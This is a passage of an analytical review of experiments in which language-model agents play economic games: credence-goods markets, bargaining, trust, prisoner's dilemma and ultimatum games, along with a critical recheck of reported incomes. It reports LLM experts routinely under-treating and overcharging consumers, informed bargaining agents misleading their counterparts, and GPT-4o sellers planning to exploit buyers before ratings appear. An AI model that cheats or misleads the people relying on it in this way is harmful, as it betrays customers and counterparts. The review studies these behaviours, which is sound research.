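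A researcher could separate the two explanations by choosing the offers instead of leaving them to the experts. With no rule, a flat price of 5 and a pair of prices of 1 and 9 have the same average, but a consumer needs at least a 32% chance of honest treatment to justify accepting the flat price and 62% to justify accepting the pair. A consumer that looks only at the average would accept both, while one that estimates that about half of experts are honest would accept only the flat price. It would also help to ask each consumer to estimate the chance of honest treatment before it chooses.

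It is harder to argue that the Claude consumers judged well. Under verifiability, they refused prices of 4 and 8, where entering is worthwhile with only a 20% chance that the expert is honest. Those prices also have equal markups, so the experts had no financial reason to cheat. The consumers refused 4 and 7 as well, where the chance needed is 17%. Either they expected very few honest experts or they required something close to a guarantee. Erlei favours the second explanation and describes them as entering only when that was the better choice even against a selfish expert. These consumers showed no "initial trust", if that means accepting some risk from a stranger.

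Under verifiability, default experts of both models posted average prices of 4 and 7. Every Claude consumer refused and every GPT-5.1 consumer accepted, so it is too strong to say that LLM agents in general don't trust strangers. The Claude consumers chose better here, because default experts of both models tended to under-treat, and consumers who accepted could expect less than the 1.6 they gave up.

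### Trade could have happened without any social preferences

Even with no rule, purely selfish experts and consumers should still trade in this market, at a high price of 3. If LLM agents lacked social preferences but otherwise played the game well, we would expect a low total income of 12 rather than no trade.

The markets emptied because the experts also priced badly. Self-interested GPT-5.1 experts posted prices of 5 and 7, attracted no one and earned nothing. If consumers had come, an expert with a high price of 3 could have earned 1 from each of them while cheating them all. GPT-5.1 consumers did come when prices were low enough. In Erlei's simulations, the LLMs' prices were closer to what a monopolist would charge, even with three competitors, although he had thought that LLMs might understand the logic of pricing better than people do.

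A lack of social preferences may still have contributed. If default experts had cared about consumers as much as human experts apparently did, more of their offers would have been worth accepting. But consumers couldn't tell in a single encounter whether an expert cared about them, so honesty alone wouldn't have persuaded them to buy. Inequity-averse experts were mostly honest with no rule in place, yet they attracted no consumers. For trade to happen, prices also had to be lower or consumers more trusting.

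These markets couldn't test for reciprocity in the strict sense, because experts chose their treatments before any consumer had approached them and so weren't responding to anyone's trust. The human experts in Erlei's experiment also chose in advance, yet they were mostly honest. Their honesty looks like a general unwillingness to cheat people, or perhaps a taste for fair outcomes. The agents' dishonesty seems to reflect a lack of this. Experiments like Cox's could test whether an LLM expert would treat a consumer better *because* that consumer had taken a risk.

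### What the instructions may have done

A default expert had no objective prompt, but its instructions were not neutral. Both papers told all agents to pretend to be a participant, to stay in character, and to "find a strategy to play this game yourself and plan ahead". An agent that reads this may reasonably conclude that it should try to win. The same text reminded experts that there would be no future visits and, where there was no liability rule, that they were not "legally obligated" to solve anyone's problem. The statement about liability is accurate and experts need to know the rule, but it also draws their attention to the fact that they can get away with cheating, just before they decide whether to do so.

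Other features push in the same direction. The labels "Player A" and "Player B" are standard in economics because they keep participants' feelings about doctors or mechanics out of the results. For an LLM agent, they also remove cues it would have in real use, where a medical assistant knows it is dealing with a patient. Erlei and Meub added hints from the comprehension questions to help agents understand how their choices affected income. Every agent also knew that the seven others were AIs, so an expert that cheated may have assumed that no person would be hurt, and a wary consumer may have distrusted AIs in particular.

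Erlei reports that the wording can change uncertain choices such as prices, but mostly did not affect treatment and billing choices. One of his later experiments supports this. He told self-interested Claude experts that their customers were human, that they were acting for a human, and that real money was at stake. With no rule, their prices fell from 5 and 8 to 3 and 5, but the experts still gave the cheap treatment and charged the high price every time. The lower prices reduce the required chance of honesty from 71% to 27%. So the experts' cheating seems fairly robust to instructions of this type, while their prices, and therefore the failure of trade, are more sensitive to them. However, these experts were explicitly told to maximise their payoff, so the test is weak evidence about default agents. A better test would drop the advice to find a strategy and the reminder about legal obligation,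 and give people the same text.

The number of markets isn't much reason for confidence, because forty or fifty repetitions with the same model and prompt only show how consistently that model responds to that prompt. When all the consumers in a condition do the same thing, running another hundred adds almost nothing. Testing other models would be much more informative, but each paper reports only one. Erlei had tried several others, including GPT-4o and some of Meta's Llama models, but had good reason to leave them out, since they had trouble following the game and gave nonsensical explanations of their choices. The one-shot evidence therefore comes from two models, neither of them recent.

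### Other markets with hidden information

*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) reports a related test of newer models, namely Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. Pairs of agents bargained once over everyday goods such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer's maximum price was always above the seller's minimum, so a deal was always possible. In some trials, one agent knew both limits while the other knew only its own limit and the range containing its opponent's. The agents had up to six rounds to agree and could send each other messages.

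The informed agents were misleading. An LLM judge scored their honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true and 2 means keeping quiet without lying. The uninformed agents were mildly credulous, scoring 2.3 to 2.7 on a similar scale. Yet for every model and condition, at least 97.5% of trials ended in a deal. The uninformed side also kept its share of the gains from trade despite being misled. When only the seller knew both limits, buyers running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 70% of the gains, apparently because the informed sellers made concessions in response to low opening bids.

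The hidden fact in the rice trades is a price limit, not a defect in the rice, despite the paper's title. A buyer who sticks to its own limit can't end up worse off by believing a lie, so these agents could trade without trusting each other. The contrast with the credence-goods markets suggests that trade failed there more because agents risked a real loss than because they were dealing with a stranger who might be dishonest. But the games differ in other ways too, and messages and several rounds of offers probably help. Nobody seems to have run the one-shot credence-goods market with models this recent.

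*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market closer to Akerlof's used-car market. Sellers knew the quality of each product, and buyers learned it only after paying. GPT-4o played both sides. A seller earned 6 by passing off a low-quality product as high-quality, which left the buyer with a loss of 4, and earned 4 from an honest high-quality sale. The market ran for several rounds with public ratings, so it wasn't a single encounter, but ratings took time to appear, so buyers had no record to go on in the opening rounds. When the researchers asked sellers about their plans before they acted, about 43% of the answers showed an intention to exploit those early rounds.

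Buyers still made 357 purchases in an average run, of which about 46 were misdescribed. When sellers could also back a claim with a deposit that a deceived buyer could collect, misdescribed purchases fell to 14 and total purchases rose to 462. Liability had a similar effect in the credence-goods markets, but here buyers were already trading without it. One likely reason they did is that the platform fixed prices at levels where both sides gained from an honest sale, so sellers could not put buyers off by charging too much. The ratings presumably helped too. Lei and colleagues ran each condition only five times, so they treat their results as evidence of the direction of the effects, not their size.

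## Trust games and other single-encounter games played by language models

The default experts in the simulated markets looked selfish, but in simpler games language models are often more generous than people. Many of them send money to a stranger, cooperate when defecting would pay more, or offer the other player more than half of a sum to be divided. Most of these experiments test the player who moves first and takes the risk. Few test the player who is trusted, whose choices show whether the model reciprocates.

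### Sending money to a stranger

In 2024, Xie and colleagues ran trust games with models that are now several generations old. GPT-4 generated 53 personas, each with a name, age, job and background, and each model played the sender as every persona. GPT-4 sent an average of $6.9 of its $10 in the trust game, where the receiver could repay, and $6.3 in the dictator game, where the receiver couldn't. People sent $6.0 and $3.6 respectively. Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 anticipates reciprocity much as people do.

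Both people and GPT-4 sent more when they could be repaid, but the chance of repayment accounts for 40% of what people sent and only 9% of what GPT-4 sent. By Cox's measure, GPT-4 was more generous than people but trusted less. GPT-4's $0.6 difference is only borderline significant (p = 0.05 in a one-tailed test), and smaller models such as Llama 2 13B showed no difference.

Another of their tests examined betrayal aversion, the reluctance to take a risk that depends on another person rather than on chance. The agent chose between a fixed sum and a risk with a 46% chance of success. When success depended on another player's choice, 72% of the GPT-4 personas took the risk, but only 21% did when it depended on a lottery. The figures for people were 54% and 29%. Neither GPT-4 nor people showed betrayal aversion in this experiment.

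These results are hard to apply to agents because GPT-4 was playing personas, and it may behave differently when it acts as itself. A persona with "a strong belief in the goodness of humanity" sent all $10, while one who worked as an analyst sent $5.

Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, tested three models without personas in July 2025. They used 36 investment-game prompts with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. In the baseline condition, the model had no instructions about its role and no earlier conversation, so it faced something close to an initial encounter. It invested the following shares of its budget:

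| Budget | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 79% | 58% | 75% |
| $1,000 | 79% | 42% | 65% |
| $100,000 | 71% | 33% | 75% |

People send about 50% in the ordinary trust game, so two of the three models sent more to a stranger than people do. But the scores combine several kinds of investment game, so they don't separate trust from generosity.

Buyl and colleagues also let the two agents chat for three turns before the game, or told the sender that it had a long working relationship with the other agent. These changes mostly raised Gemini's investments but made little difference to GPT-4o's. DeepSeek invested less after a friendly chat when the stakes were high. If LLM agents needed a shared history before taking a risk, we would expect all three models to invest little at first and more once they were acquainted.

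### Relying on a stranger's ability

Plebe (2026), in *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models*, studied trust without using money. Each of 19 models directed a team of six agents in scenarios set at a fire, on a farm and in a school. The program proposed an agent for each task, and the model decided whether to trust that agent with it. Gemma-2-9B accepted 10% of the proposals and Llama-2-7B accepted 74%. About half of the possible pairings of agent and task were likely to succeed, so a model with good judgment would have accepted roughly half of the proposals. Nine of the eleven OpenAI and Anthropic models accepted between 46% and 56%.

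One of those nine was the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 47%. The October 2024 version refused every offer in Erlei's market unless a liability rule guaranteed treatment. In Plebe's simulation, the model watched every agent attempt every task before it made any decisions, and agents failed because they were unsuited to the work, not because they were dishonest. Claude may have been willing to rely on others only after it had evidence about them. This would fit the conjecture about initial trust, but the two settings differ in too many ways for the comparison to settle it.

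A model's description of its own trust is poor evidence of what it will do. Plebe also gave the models a questionnaire with items such as "It is easy for me to trust others", and most scored near or above the human average. Llama-2-7B had the lowest score, yet it accepted the most proposals, including many for agents badly suited to the task. Buyl and colleagues likewise found that conditions that raised a model's stated trust often left its investments unchanged or lowered them.

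### What models expect back, and what they return

A sender's choice depends partly on what it expects to get back. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, estimated this expectation for 20 models. They showed a model five past transactions between a Player A and a Player B and asked what fraction of the money Player B would return next time. They then generated five new transactions in which Player B returned that fraction on average, showed them to the model and asked again. Because five transactions carry little information, after enough repetitions the answers depend on the model's initial assumption rather than on the first transactions it saw. They ran 270 chains of 30 such steps for each model.

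Human receivers return 37% of what they receive on average. GPT-4.1's answers came closest to the human distribution, while GPT-5.2 and Grok-4.1-Fast underestimated how much people return. A sender breaks even when the receiver returns a third, so a model that expects less than that and cares only about money should send nothing. A newer model could therefore send little because it expects other players to return little.

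Yan and colleagues asked the model to imagine that it was a behavioural economist and predict what someone else would do, though they describe the resulting estimates as measures of trustworthiness. They tested repayment only once, with GPT-4.1 as a receiver that had seen a single past transaction. A formula that combined GPT-4.1's estimated expectations with that transaction predicted its returns fairly well (a correlation of 0.82). Replacing those expectations with the assumption that every possible share was equally likely worked almost as well (0.79), so GPT-4.1 seems mainly to have followed the one example it had seen. An agent like that would repay trust or keep the money depending on what the people around it did, whatever the sender had done.

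A receiver who returns more after a larger transfer may be reciprocating, since a larger transfer is usually a kinder act, or may only want equal payoffs. If both players start with $10 and the transfer is tripled, a receiver who only wants equal payoffs always returns two-thirds of the money received, which is $4 after a transfer of $2 and $20 after a transfer of $10.

Returning a larger share of larger transfers wouldn't prove reciprocity, because a receiver that only equalizes payoffs would do the same. If the sender starts with $10, the receiver starts with nothing and the transfer is tripled, equal payoffs after a transfer of *s* dollars require a return of 2*s* − 5 dollars. That is $1 of the $9 received after a transfer of $3, but $15 of the $30 received after a transfer of $10.

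Yan and colleagues assume that the expected share is the same for transfers of every size, a limitation they acknowledge, so their method can't show whether the share rises with the size of the transfer. Xie and colleagues tested only senders in the one-shot game, and Buyl and colleagues measured only investments. None of the three studies gave a receiver the same balances both when a sender had chosen them and when no sender had, which is the comparison needed to separate reciprocity from a preference for equality.

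Yan and colleagues varied how the sender was described. GPT-4.1 predicted a return of about 18% to a sender described as neither warm nor competent, and about 45% to one described as both. Warmth alone added 16 percentage points, compared with only 2 for competence alone. The predicted return depended on the stranger's reputation for kindness, before the stranger had done anything kind in the game.

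### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns more points whatever the other player does. A player who cooperates both risks being exploited and declines to exploit the other, so the game mixes trust with trustworthiness. A single round can't reveal reciprocity, because neither player sees the other's choice before making their own.

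In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games. Across ten cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time. Affonso cites a meta-analysis in which people cooperated about 37% of the time in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Scores on an index of trusting behaviour in trust games ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5.

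Cooperation fell with each generation of OpenAI's "Mini" models, from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% in GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% in GPT-5 Mini. It rose with each generation of Google's "Flash" models, from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% in Gemini 2.5 and 56.8% in Gemini 3. Size also seems to matter, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Affonso attributes the differences mainly to each company's training methods, but his experiment can't show which part of the training is responsible.

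The overall rates aren't strictly comparable, because most of the smaller models played against one another as well as against fixed strategies, such as always defecting, while the nine larger models faced only the fixed strategies and played each combination once. First-round choices avoid this problem, because the model doesn't know anything about its partner yet. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in 99–100% of first rounds and Gemini 3 Pro in 87%, while GPT-5 Nano stayed below 3% in every round.

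The models differ greatly in how they treat a stranger, but most of these games lasted ten rounds, as stated in the instructions. Even a selfish player might cooperate in the first round to encourage cooperation later. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell to zero in the final round, when cooperating could no longer bring a reward, so its earlier cooperation appears to have been a way to get cooperation in return.

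The two Claude Opus models still cooperated in 56–57% of final rounds, compared with 10–20% for people in similar games. Over the whole game, Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner had defected, so most of its final-round cooperation was probably with partners who had just cooperated. This is the best evidence in these experiments that an LLM agent returns cooperation even when defecting would earn it more. The models could also be copying their partner's last move without taking into account that the game is about to end, and Affonso says his design can't rule out that kind of explanation.

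*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) came closer to a series of single encounters by telling the model that its partner would change from round to round. In the human experiment used for comparison, people with changing partners cooperated 28.5% of the time. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in all 100 rounds, Gemma 7B in 88%, Falcon 7B at a similarly high rate, and Microsoft's Phi Mini in 50%.

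This is a small study by two high-school students, with one run of 100 rounds for each model and condition and no significance tests. The game labelled the cooperative choice blue and the other choice yellow, and the printed instructions listed blue first, so a model that always picks the first option would look perfectly cooperative. Affonso avoided this problem by randomising both the labels and their order.

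The instructions also told the models to maximise their total points. With changing partners, yellow earned one more point than blue in every case, so a model that chose blue 100 times was not following that instruction. Small models like these may have failed to work out the payoffs, which would make their cooperation poor evidence of social preferences.

### Offers that another player can refuse

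In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and the responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing. People typically offer 40–50% of the sum.

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, ran this game with six models and sums from $10 to $10,000. In separate prompts, they asked the models for the lowest share the responder should accept.

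| Model | Average offer | Average lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

The two smallest models offered more than half on average. Araujo and Uhlig call this an "altruistic mode" and suspect that it comes from training models to be polite and helpful. But the models' explanations mostly mention the danger of rejection. Mistral, for example, advised someone to keep $1 of $10 and give $9 to another AI to make acceptance more likely. Such caution is excessive, and it wouldn't lead the same model to give money to someone who couldn't refuse it.

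Llama 3.3 70B's generous offers were bad strategy. When it divided its own money with another AI, it gave up 96% of what it could have kept if the other AI had accepted offers as low as Llama itself accepts. Araujo and Uhlig caution that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its offer, so neither altruism nor fear of rejection is certain to explain it.

Responders in the game can show negative reciprocity, which is repaying unkindness at one's own expense. GPT-5 mini would accept almost any offer, so it showed no willingness to pay to punish a stingy proposer. Mistral demanded nearly half, which could reflect either reciprocity or a dislike of having less than the other player. Researchers could distinguish the two by having a random draw make some of the low offers. A reciprocating responder would accept more of those, because nobody chose to be unkind.

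### Does reasoning make models less generous?

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared models with and without built-in reasoning in cooperation and punishment games. The reasoning models cooperated less and punished selfishness less. The title refers to a similar pattern in people, who in some experiments give more when they decide quickly. If the effect is general, training agents to reason more should make them less generous.

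When Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4 to think step by step, its average transfer rose by $0.02. But the agents already wrote out their beliefs, desires and intentions before choosing, so the extra instruction may have added little.

Affonso's data include two models that played with thinking switched on and off. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated just under 40% of the time in both settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. These comparisons isolate the effect of thinking better than comparisons between different models, which differ in more ways. But the models still wrote some visible reasoning with thinking off, so the comparison is between less reasoning and more.

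The length of the game may matter too. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, reasoning about one's own payoff always favours defecting. Over ten rounds, it can favour cooperating at first and defecting at the end, as Gemini 3 Pro did. A reasoning model could therefore cooperate as much as a non-reasoning one in Affonso's games and still be much less generous in a one-shot game.

Comparing different models is even less informative about the effect of reasoning. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, the DeepSeek model wrote long chains of reasoning and offered 33%. The small Llama and Mistral models offered more, while Gemma, which did not use a long thinking mode, offered 23%. Reasoning may also help by letting a model see that another player has good reason to be honest. A better test would switch reasoning on and off in a current model while it plays the receiver in a single encounter,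 because the receiver always earns more by keeping the money.

### Remembered games and imaginary money

These games are famous, so models' training data probably includes many descriptions of them. A model may recognise the trust game and send the $5 it associates with human senders, or recognise the prisoner's dilemma and defect, which is the textbook answer. Neither choice would reveal much about how the model treats strangers in a situation it doesn't recognise.

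Yan and colleagues' study is especially vulnerable to this problem because their prompt described the standard trust game, including the tripled transfer, and asked for a researcher's prediction. GPT-4.1 may have matched the human distribution because it knew the published results. Knowing those results would help a sender, but it isn't the same as being disposed to repay.

Araujo and Uhlig considered whether their models were copying answers from the literature and concluded from the models' explanations that this played little or no part. The explanations can't settle the question, since a model can draw on its training data without citing it, and many of the low offers came with textbook reasoning about what a rational responder would accept. The best evidence against simple copying comes from the strangest offers, such as giving away 90% of the money, which neither game theory nor human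 experiments would lead a model to do.

Hiding the name of a game, as Gao and Raffo did, probably doesn't disguise it enough when the payoffs keep their familiar structure. Changing the numbers so that the memorized answer is wrong would work better. If the experimenter halved each transfer instead of tripling it, a sender would lose money even if the receiver returned everything. A sender who wanted either to profit or to increase the total payoff should then send nothing. A model that still sent $5 would probably be repeating an answer from its training data.

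Wording also has large effects. In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, Llama 3.3 70B offered another AI about 92% of $10 when the prompt said the model had the money. When a user had the money and asked for advice, it recommended offering about 20% on average. A shift this large suggests that the model has no fixed standard for how much a stranger should get, although a person might also be more careful with a client's money. Gemma 3 offered about half of $10 to another AI but only about 11% to a person, while four of the other models offered more to people than to AIs on average. Researchers who test only one prompt can easily mistake a reaction to its wording for a stable preference.

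The money in these games is also imaginary. Models do respond to the amounts in the prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash invested a smaller share of $100,000 than of $10, and four of Araujo and Uhlig's six models offered a smaller share when the sum was larger. But these results don't show that the models would make the same choices with real money in a customer's bank account. A fair comparison would need human participants who play for imaginary money under the same instructions.

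### Generous senders and dishonest experts

Differences between the models tested explain some of the apparent contradiction between these results and the fraud in the expert markets. The market experiments used GPT-5.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The most cooperative models in Affonso's games were Claude models from the 4.5 and 4.6 generations, and many of the other generous players were small open models. GPT-5 Nano and GPT-5 mini, which belong to the same broad family as GPT-5.1, were among the least generous. None of these studies had the same model play both the trust game and the expert market under the same instructions.

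The roles also differ. The expert moves last, when the consumer can no longer walk away, and so is in the position of the receiver in the trust game. Most of the generosity described above comes from senders, and an agent that values efficiency can send generously without having any reason to repay.

This can explain some of the fraud but not all of it. In the altruism model, an agent sends money if it values a stranger's dollar at more than a third of its own, and such an agent may well overcharge. But an agent that values a stranger's dollar at more than 0.4 of its own will treat a serious problem properly. Only an agent between a third and 0.4 would send a stranger money and also leave a customer's problem unsolved to save money.

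If one model did both, it would probably be because the two settings prompt different behaviour. In the trust game, a player decides how much to send to another person, which makes generosity an obvious option. The market instructions told experts to find a strategy and plan ahead and, where experts had no legal obligation to solve the problem, reminded them of that. An expert also had to set prices and choose treatments for four customers at once, which is more like running a business than sharing money. People behave very differently in those two roles in human writing, and a model trained on it may reproduce the difference without weighing anyone's payoff in either game.

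## Repeated dealings between language-model agents

An agent that won't take a risk on a stranger might still cooperate with a partner whose conduct it has seen. To test this, Erlei and Meub also ran their GPT-5.1 market for 16 rounds with the same four experts and four consumers throughout. Trade recovered even though the experts kept cheating. Consumers came back mainly because prices fell, so entering the market required less trust.

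### Sixteen rounds in the same market

Erlei and Meub ran 15 markets in each condition, with either no rule or verifiability. They left out liability, under which everyone had already traded in a single round. All the agents knew how many rounds there would be. After each round, a consumer's prompt listed the prices it had seen, its choice of expert and its earnings. An expert's prompt listed its prices, number of customers and earnings.

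In half of the conditions, each expert kept the same label throughout the game, so a consumer could recognise an expert that had treated it badly. Erlei and Meub call this reputation, although consumers never learned how an expert had treated anyone else. In the other half, the labels changed at random every round, which made the experts effectively anonymous.

Experts told to care about fairness or the total payoff were mostly honest, as they had been in a single round. The results below are for default and self-interested experts.

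With no rule, the opening prices of self-interested experts attracted almost nobody. The high price then fell to between 4 and 6 and the low price to between 1.5 and 3.8. Erlei and Meub report that almost all consumers entered from round 4 onward. Their averages suggest that this slightly overstates entry when experts were anonymous, because only 67% of consumers entered over the whole game, and full entry from round 4 would give at least 81% even if nobody had entered earlier. When consumers could recognise experts, 78% entered. With default experts, 77% entered when experts were anonymous and 88% when consumers could recognise them.

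The experts did not become honest with experience. With no rule, self-interested experts under-treated every customer who had a big problem. Default experts under-treated almost all of these customers when the experts were anonymous, and 87% when the experts were recognisable.

Erlei and Meub think that consumers looked only at prices, as in the one-shot markets. The entry threshold is the lowest chance of honest treatment at which entering was worthwhile. At the average prices of the experts who attracted customers, it was 8–25%, depending on the condition. GPT-5.1 consumers had accepted prices with a threshold of 37% in a single round, so they didn't have to become any more trusting for trade to start.

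Under verifiability, consumers didn't need to trust the experts. They paid an average of 2.7 to 2.9, nearly always for the cheap treatment, which works half the time. At that price, buying is worth about 2.2 even to a consumer who is certain of being under-treated, compared with 1.6 for staying out. Competition produced roughly what the theory predicts for selfish experts with no rule. The experts never learned to attract customers by posting equal markups, which could have doubled the market's income.

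Price competition also concentrated customers among fewer experts. Experts with at least one customer served an average of between 2.5 and 3.4 of the four customers, compared with about 1.5 in the equivalent human markets.

### Checking the reported income

Some of the incomes that Erlei and Meub report are too high for this much fraud. They report a total income of 15.2 per round for self-interested, anonymous experts with no rule. Giving the cheap treatment for a small problem creates 8 (a benefit of 10 minus a cost of 2), and giving it for a big problem loses 2. If half of all problems are big, each visit creates 3 on average, so four visits create 12. A third of consumers stayed out and collected 1.6 each instead, which lowers the expected total to 10.1.

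The following check uses the paper's figures but is not in the paper. If t is the share of consumers who enter, s is the share of their problems that are small, and experts under-treat every big problem, then:

Income = 4 · [t · (8s − 2(1 − s)) + 1.6 · (1 − t)]

With t at 0.666, an income of 15.2 requires s to be about 0.69. The experts' earnings look right, because they made about 1.97 per visit, close to the average price of 3.95 minus the cost of 2. The extra income went to consumers, so a treatment that solves only small problems must have solved theirs in about 69% of visits.

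The table repeats the calculation for all eight conditions, allowing for the few big problems that experts treated properly.

| Experts | Rule | Consumers can recognise experts | Consumers who entered | Big problems under-treated | Reported income per round | Share of small problems this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | None | No | 77% | 100% | 14.6 | 63% |
| Default | None | Yes | 88% | 87% | 20.2 | 73% |
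| Self-interested | None | No | 67% | 100% | 15.2 | 69% |
| Self-interested | None | Yes | 78% | 100% | 9.8 | 47% |
| Default | Verifiability | No | 99% | 100% | 8.0 | 40% |
| Default | Verifiability | Yes | 100% | 99% | 15.2 | 58% |
| Self-interested | Verifiability | No | 89% | 97% | 9.9 | 45% |
| Self-interested | Verifiability | Yes | 100% | 100% | 12.6 | 51% |

An uneven draw of problems is the most obvious explanation, and the paper's regression tables partly confirm it. They show how often an expert faced at least one big problem among the four consumers. With an even draw, this should happen in 15 of every 16 rounds, or about 1,800 of the 1,920 cases for each type of expert. In the markets with default experts and no rule, it happened only 1,464 times, far too few to be chance if problems were drawn independently. That count suggests that about 30% of problems were big, close to the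 32% implied by the incomes.

For self-interested experts with no rule, the count was 1,776, close to what an even draw would give, so their high income when anonymous remains unexplained. Erlei and Meub have posted their agents' answers online, so someone could settle this by recounting the problems.

### Comparison with people

The human data come from the 2011 experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, which had 936 participants. Erlei and Meub reprint the results for the four conditions that match their own.

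Human experts also cheated a lot in this market. When there was no rule and they were anonymous, they under-treated 73% of big problems and overcharged 79% of the time. These rates fell to 64% and 62% when consumers could recognise the experts. But in Erlei's one-shot experiment with people, only 15–20% of experts chose to overcharge. The human benchmark for agents' honesty therefore depends heavily on which experiment is used.

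Erlei and Meub report an efficiency of 0.13 to 0.14 for people with no rule and 0.19 to 0.78 for default and self-interested agents, but these figures aren't comparable. Efficiency is the share of the possible gain from trade that the market achieved, so a market with no trade scores 0 and a market with an income of 24 scores 1. Income with no trade was 6.4 in the agents' market but 12.8 in the human one, where idle sellers also received 1.6. A human income of 14.3 therefore scores 0.13, while an agent income of 14.6 scores 0.47.

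A fairer comparison takes the reported rates of entry and treatment, assumes that half of problems are small, and pays 1.6 only to consumers who stay out. This gives the following incomes per round:

| | No rule, anonymous experts | No rule, recognisable experts | Verifiability, anonymous experts | Verifiability, recognisable experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 17.3 |
| Default agents | 10.7 | 12.7 | 11.9 | 12.0 |
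| Self-interested agents | 10.1 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 12.0 |

With this adjustment, people come out ahead in every condition, because more of the human experts treated big problems properly. The adjustment is rough because it assumes that everyone would have behaved the same with a different draw of problems, but consumers who saw more failures might have left. Human sellers might also have behaved differently if they had earned nothing when idle. Even so, the paper's efficiency figures don't show that default or self-interested agents outperform people once they share a history.

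Erlei's figure of 61% for people in a one-shot market with no rule is a share of the maximum income. It would be about 47% on the scale that Erlei and Meub use for agents.

### Reputation and punishment

Erlei and Meub call the effects of reputation ambiguous. With no rule, when consumers could recognise experts, reported income fell from 15.2 to 9.8 if the experts were self-interested and rose from 14.6 to 20.2 if they were default. Adjusted income rose in both cases, by 0.7 and 2.0 respectively, so most of the contradiction seems to come from the draw of problems or whatever else inflated the reported incomes.

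The adjustment shrinks the effect of verifiability in the same way. Reported income fell in three of the four comparisons, by as much as 6.6, but the adjusted changes range from a loss of 0.7 to a gain of 1.6. Adjusted human incomes rise by about 3 in both comparisons. Dulleck and colleagues call the effect "at best a minor" one, but they were judging their whole experiment, including markets without competition, against a theory that predicts full efficiency.

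Reputation made default experts slightly more honest. With no rule, the share of big problems they planned to under-treat was about six percentage points lower when consumers could recognise the experts. The share they actually under-treated was 13 points lower, perhaps because consumers more often chose the more honest experts. For self-interested experts, the change was negligible.

Erlei and Meub blame the persistence of fraud on consumers' failure to punish it. But a consumer can't single out a cheat to punish if the experts are anonymous. If they are recognisable, the consumer still gains little by switching when all four experts have the same instructions and nearly all of them cheat. Its only effective response is to leave the market, which makes sense only if entering pays less than 1.6.

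In three of the four conditions with no rule, consumers earned 1.6 to 3.1 per visit, partly because so many of their problems were solved. In the fourth, where experts were self-interested and recognisable, consumers earned about 0.7 per visit, but most still kept coming. That is the best evidence that these agents don't learn from being cheated. A better test would put one honest expert among three dishonest ones at the same prices, to see whether consumers find the honest one and stay with it.

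### Retaliation and forgiveness

The repeated prisoner's dilemma tests direct reciprocity more clearly, because each player sees what the other did and can respond in kind. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and some other models of its time play ten rounds. Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other got nothing.

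GPT-4 began by cooperating, so it did trust an opponent it had just met. But when the opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never cooperated again. The result was the same when the researchers reordered and renamed the options, changed the cover story or lengthened the game.

GPT-4's refusal to forgive a single defection looks like a grudge, but it was also profitable. GPT-4 earned 90 points by defecting in the remaining nine rounds, and its opponent earned 10. If it had forgiven the defection, they would have earned 72 and 82. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the opponent would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected from the start. That looks more like taking advantage of a player who won't hit back than like retaliation. Telling GPT-4 that the other player could make mistakes led it to cooperate again after a defection,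 as a similar message does with people.

In another game, two players chose between football and ballet, and earned something only if they chose the same option. One preferred football and the other ballet. When they matched, the player who preferred that option earned 10 and the other earned 7. People often solve this by taking turns. Against an opponent that alternated, GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the two matched in only half of the rounds. Over ten rounds it would have earned 50, compared with 85 for taking turns.

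GPT-4 could predict the alternation from round 5 onward, and it started taking turns when Akata and colleagues made it state a prediction before each choice. The shared history contained the information it needed to cooperate, but it didn't use it unprompted. The researchers had the models answer with a single token and no reasoning, which current agents rarely do. Some newer models are less rigid, as Claude Opus 4.6 was in Affonso's games.

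### Broken promises

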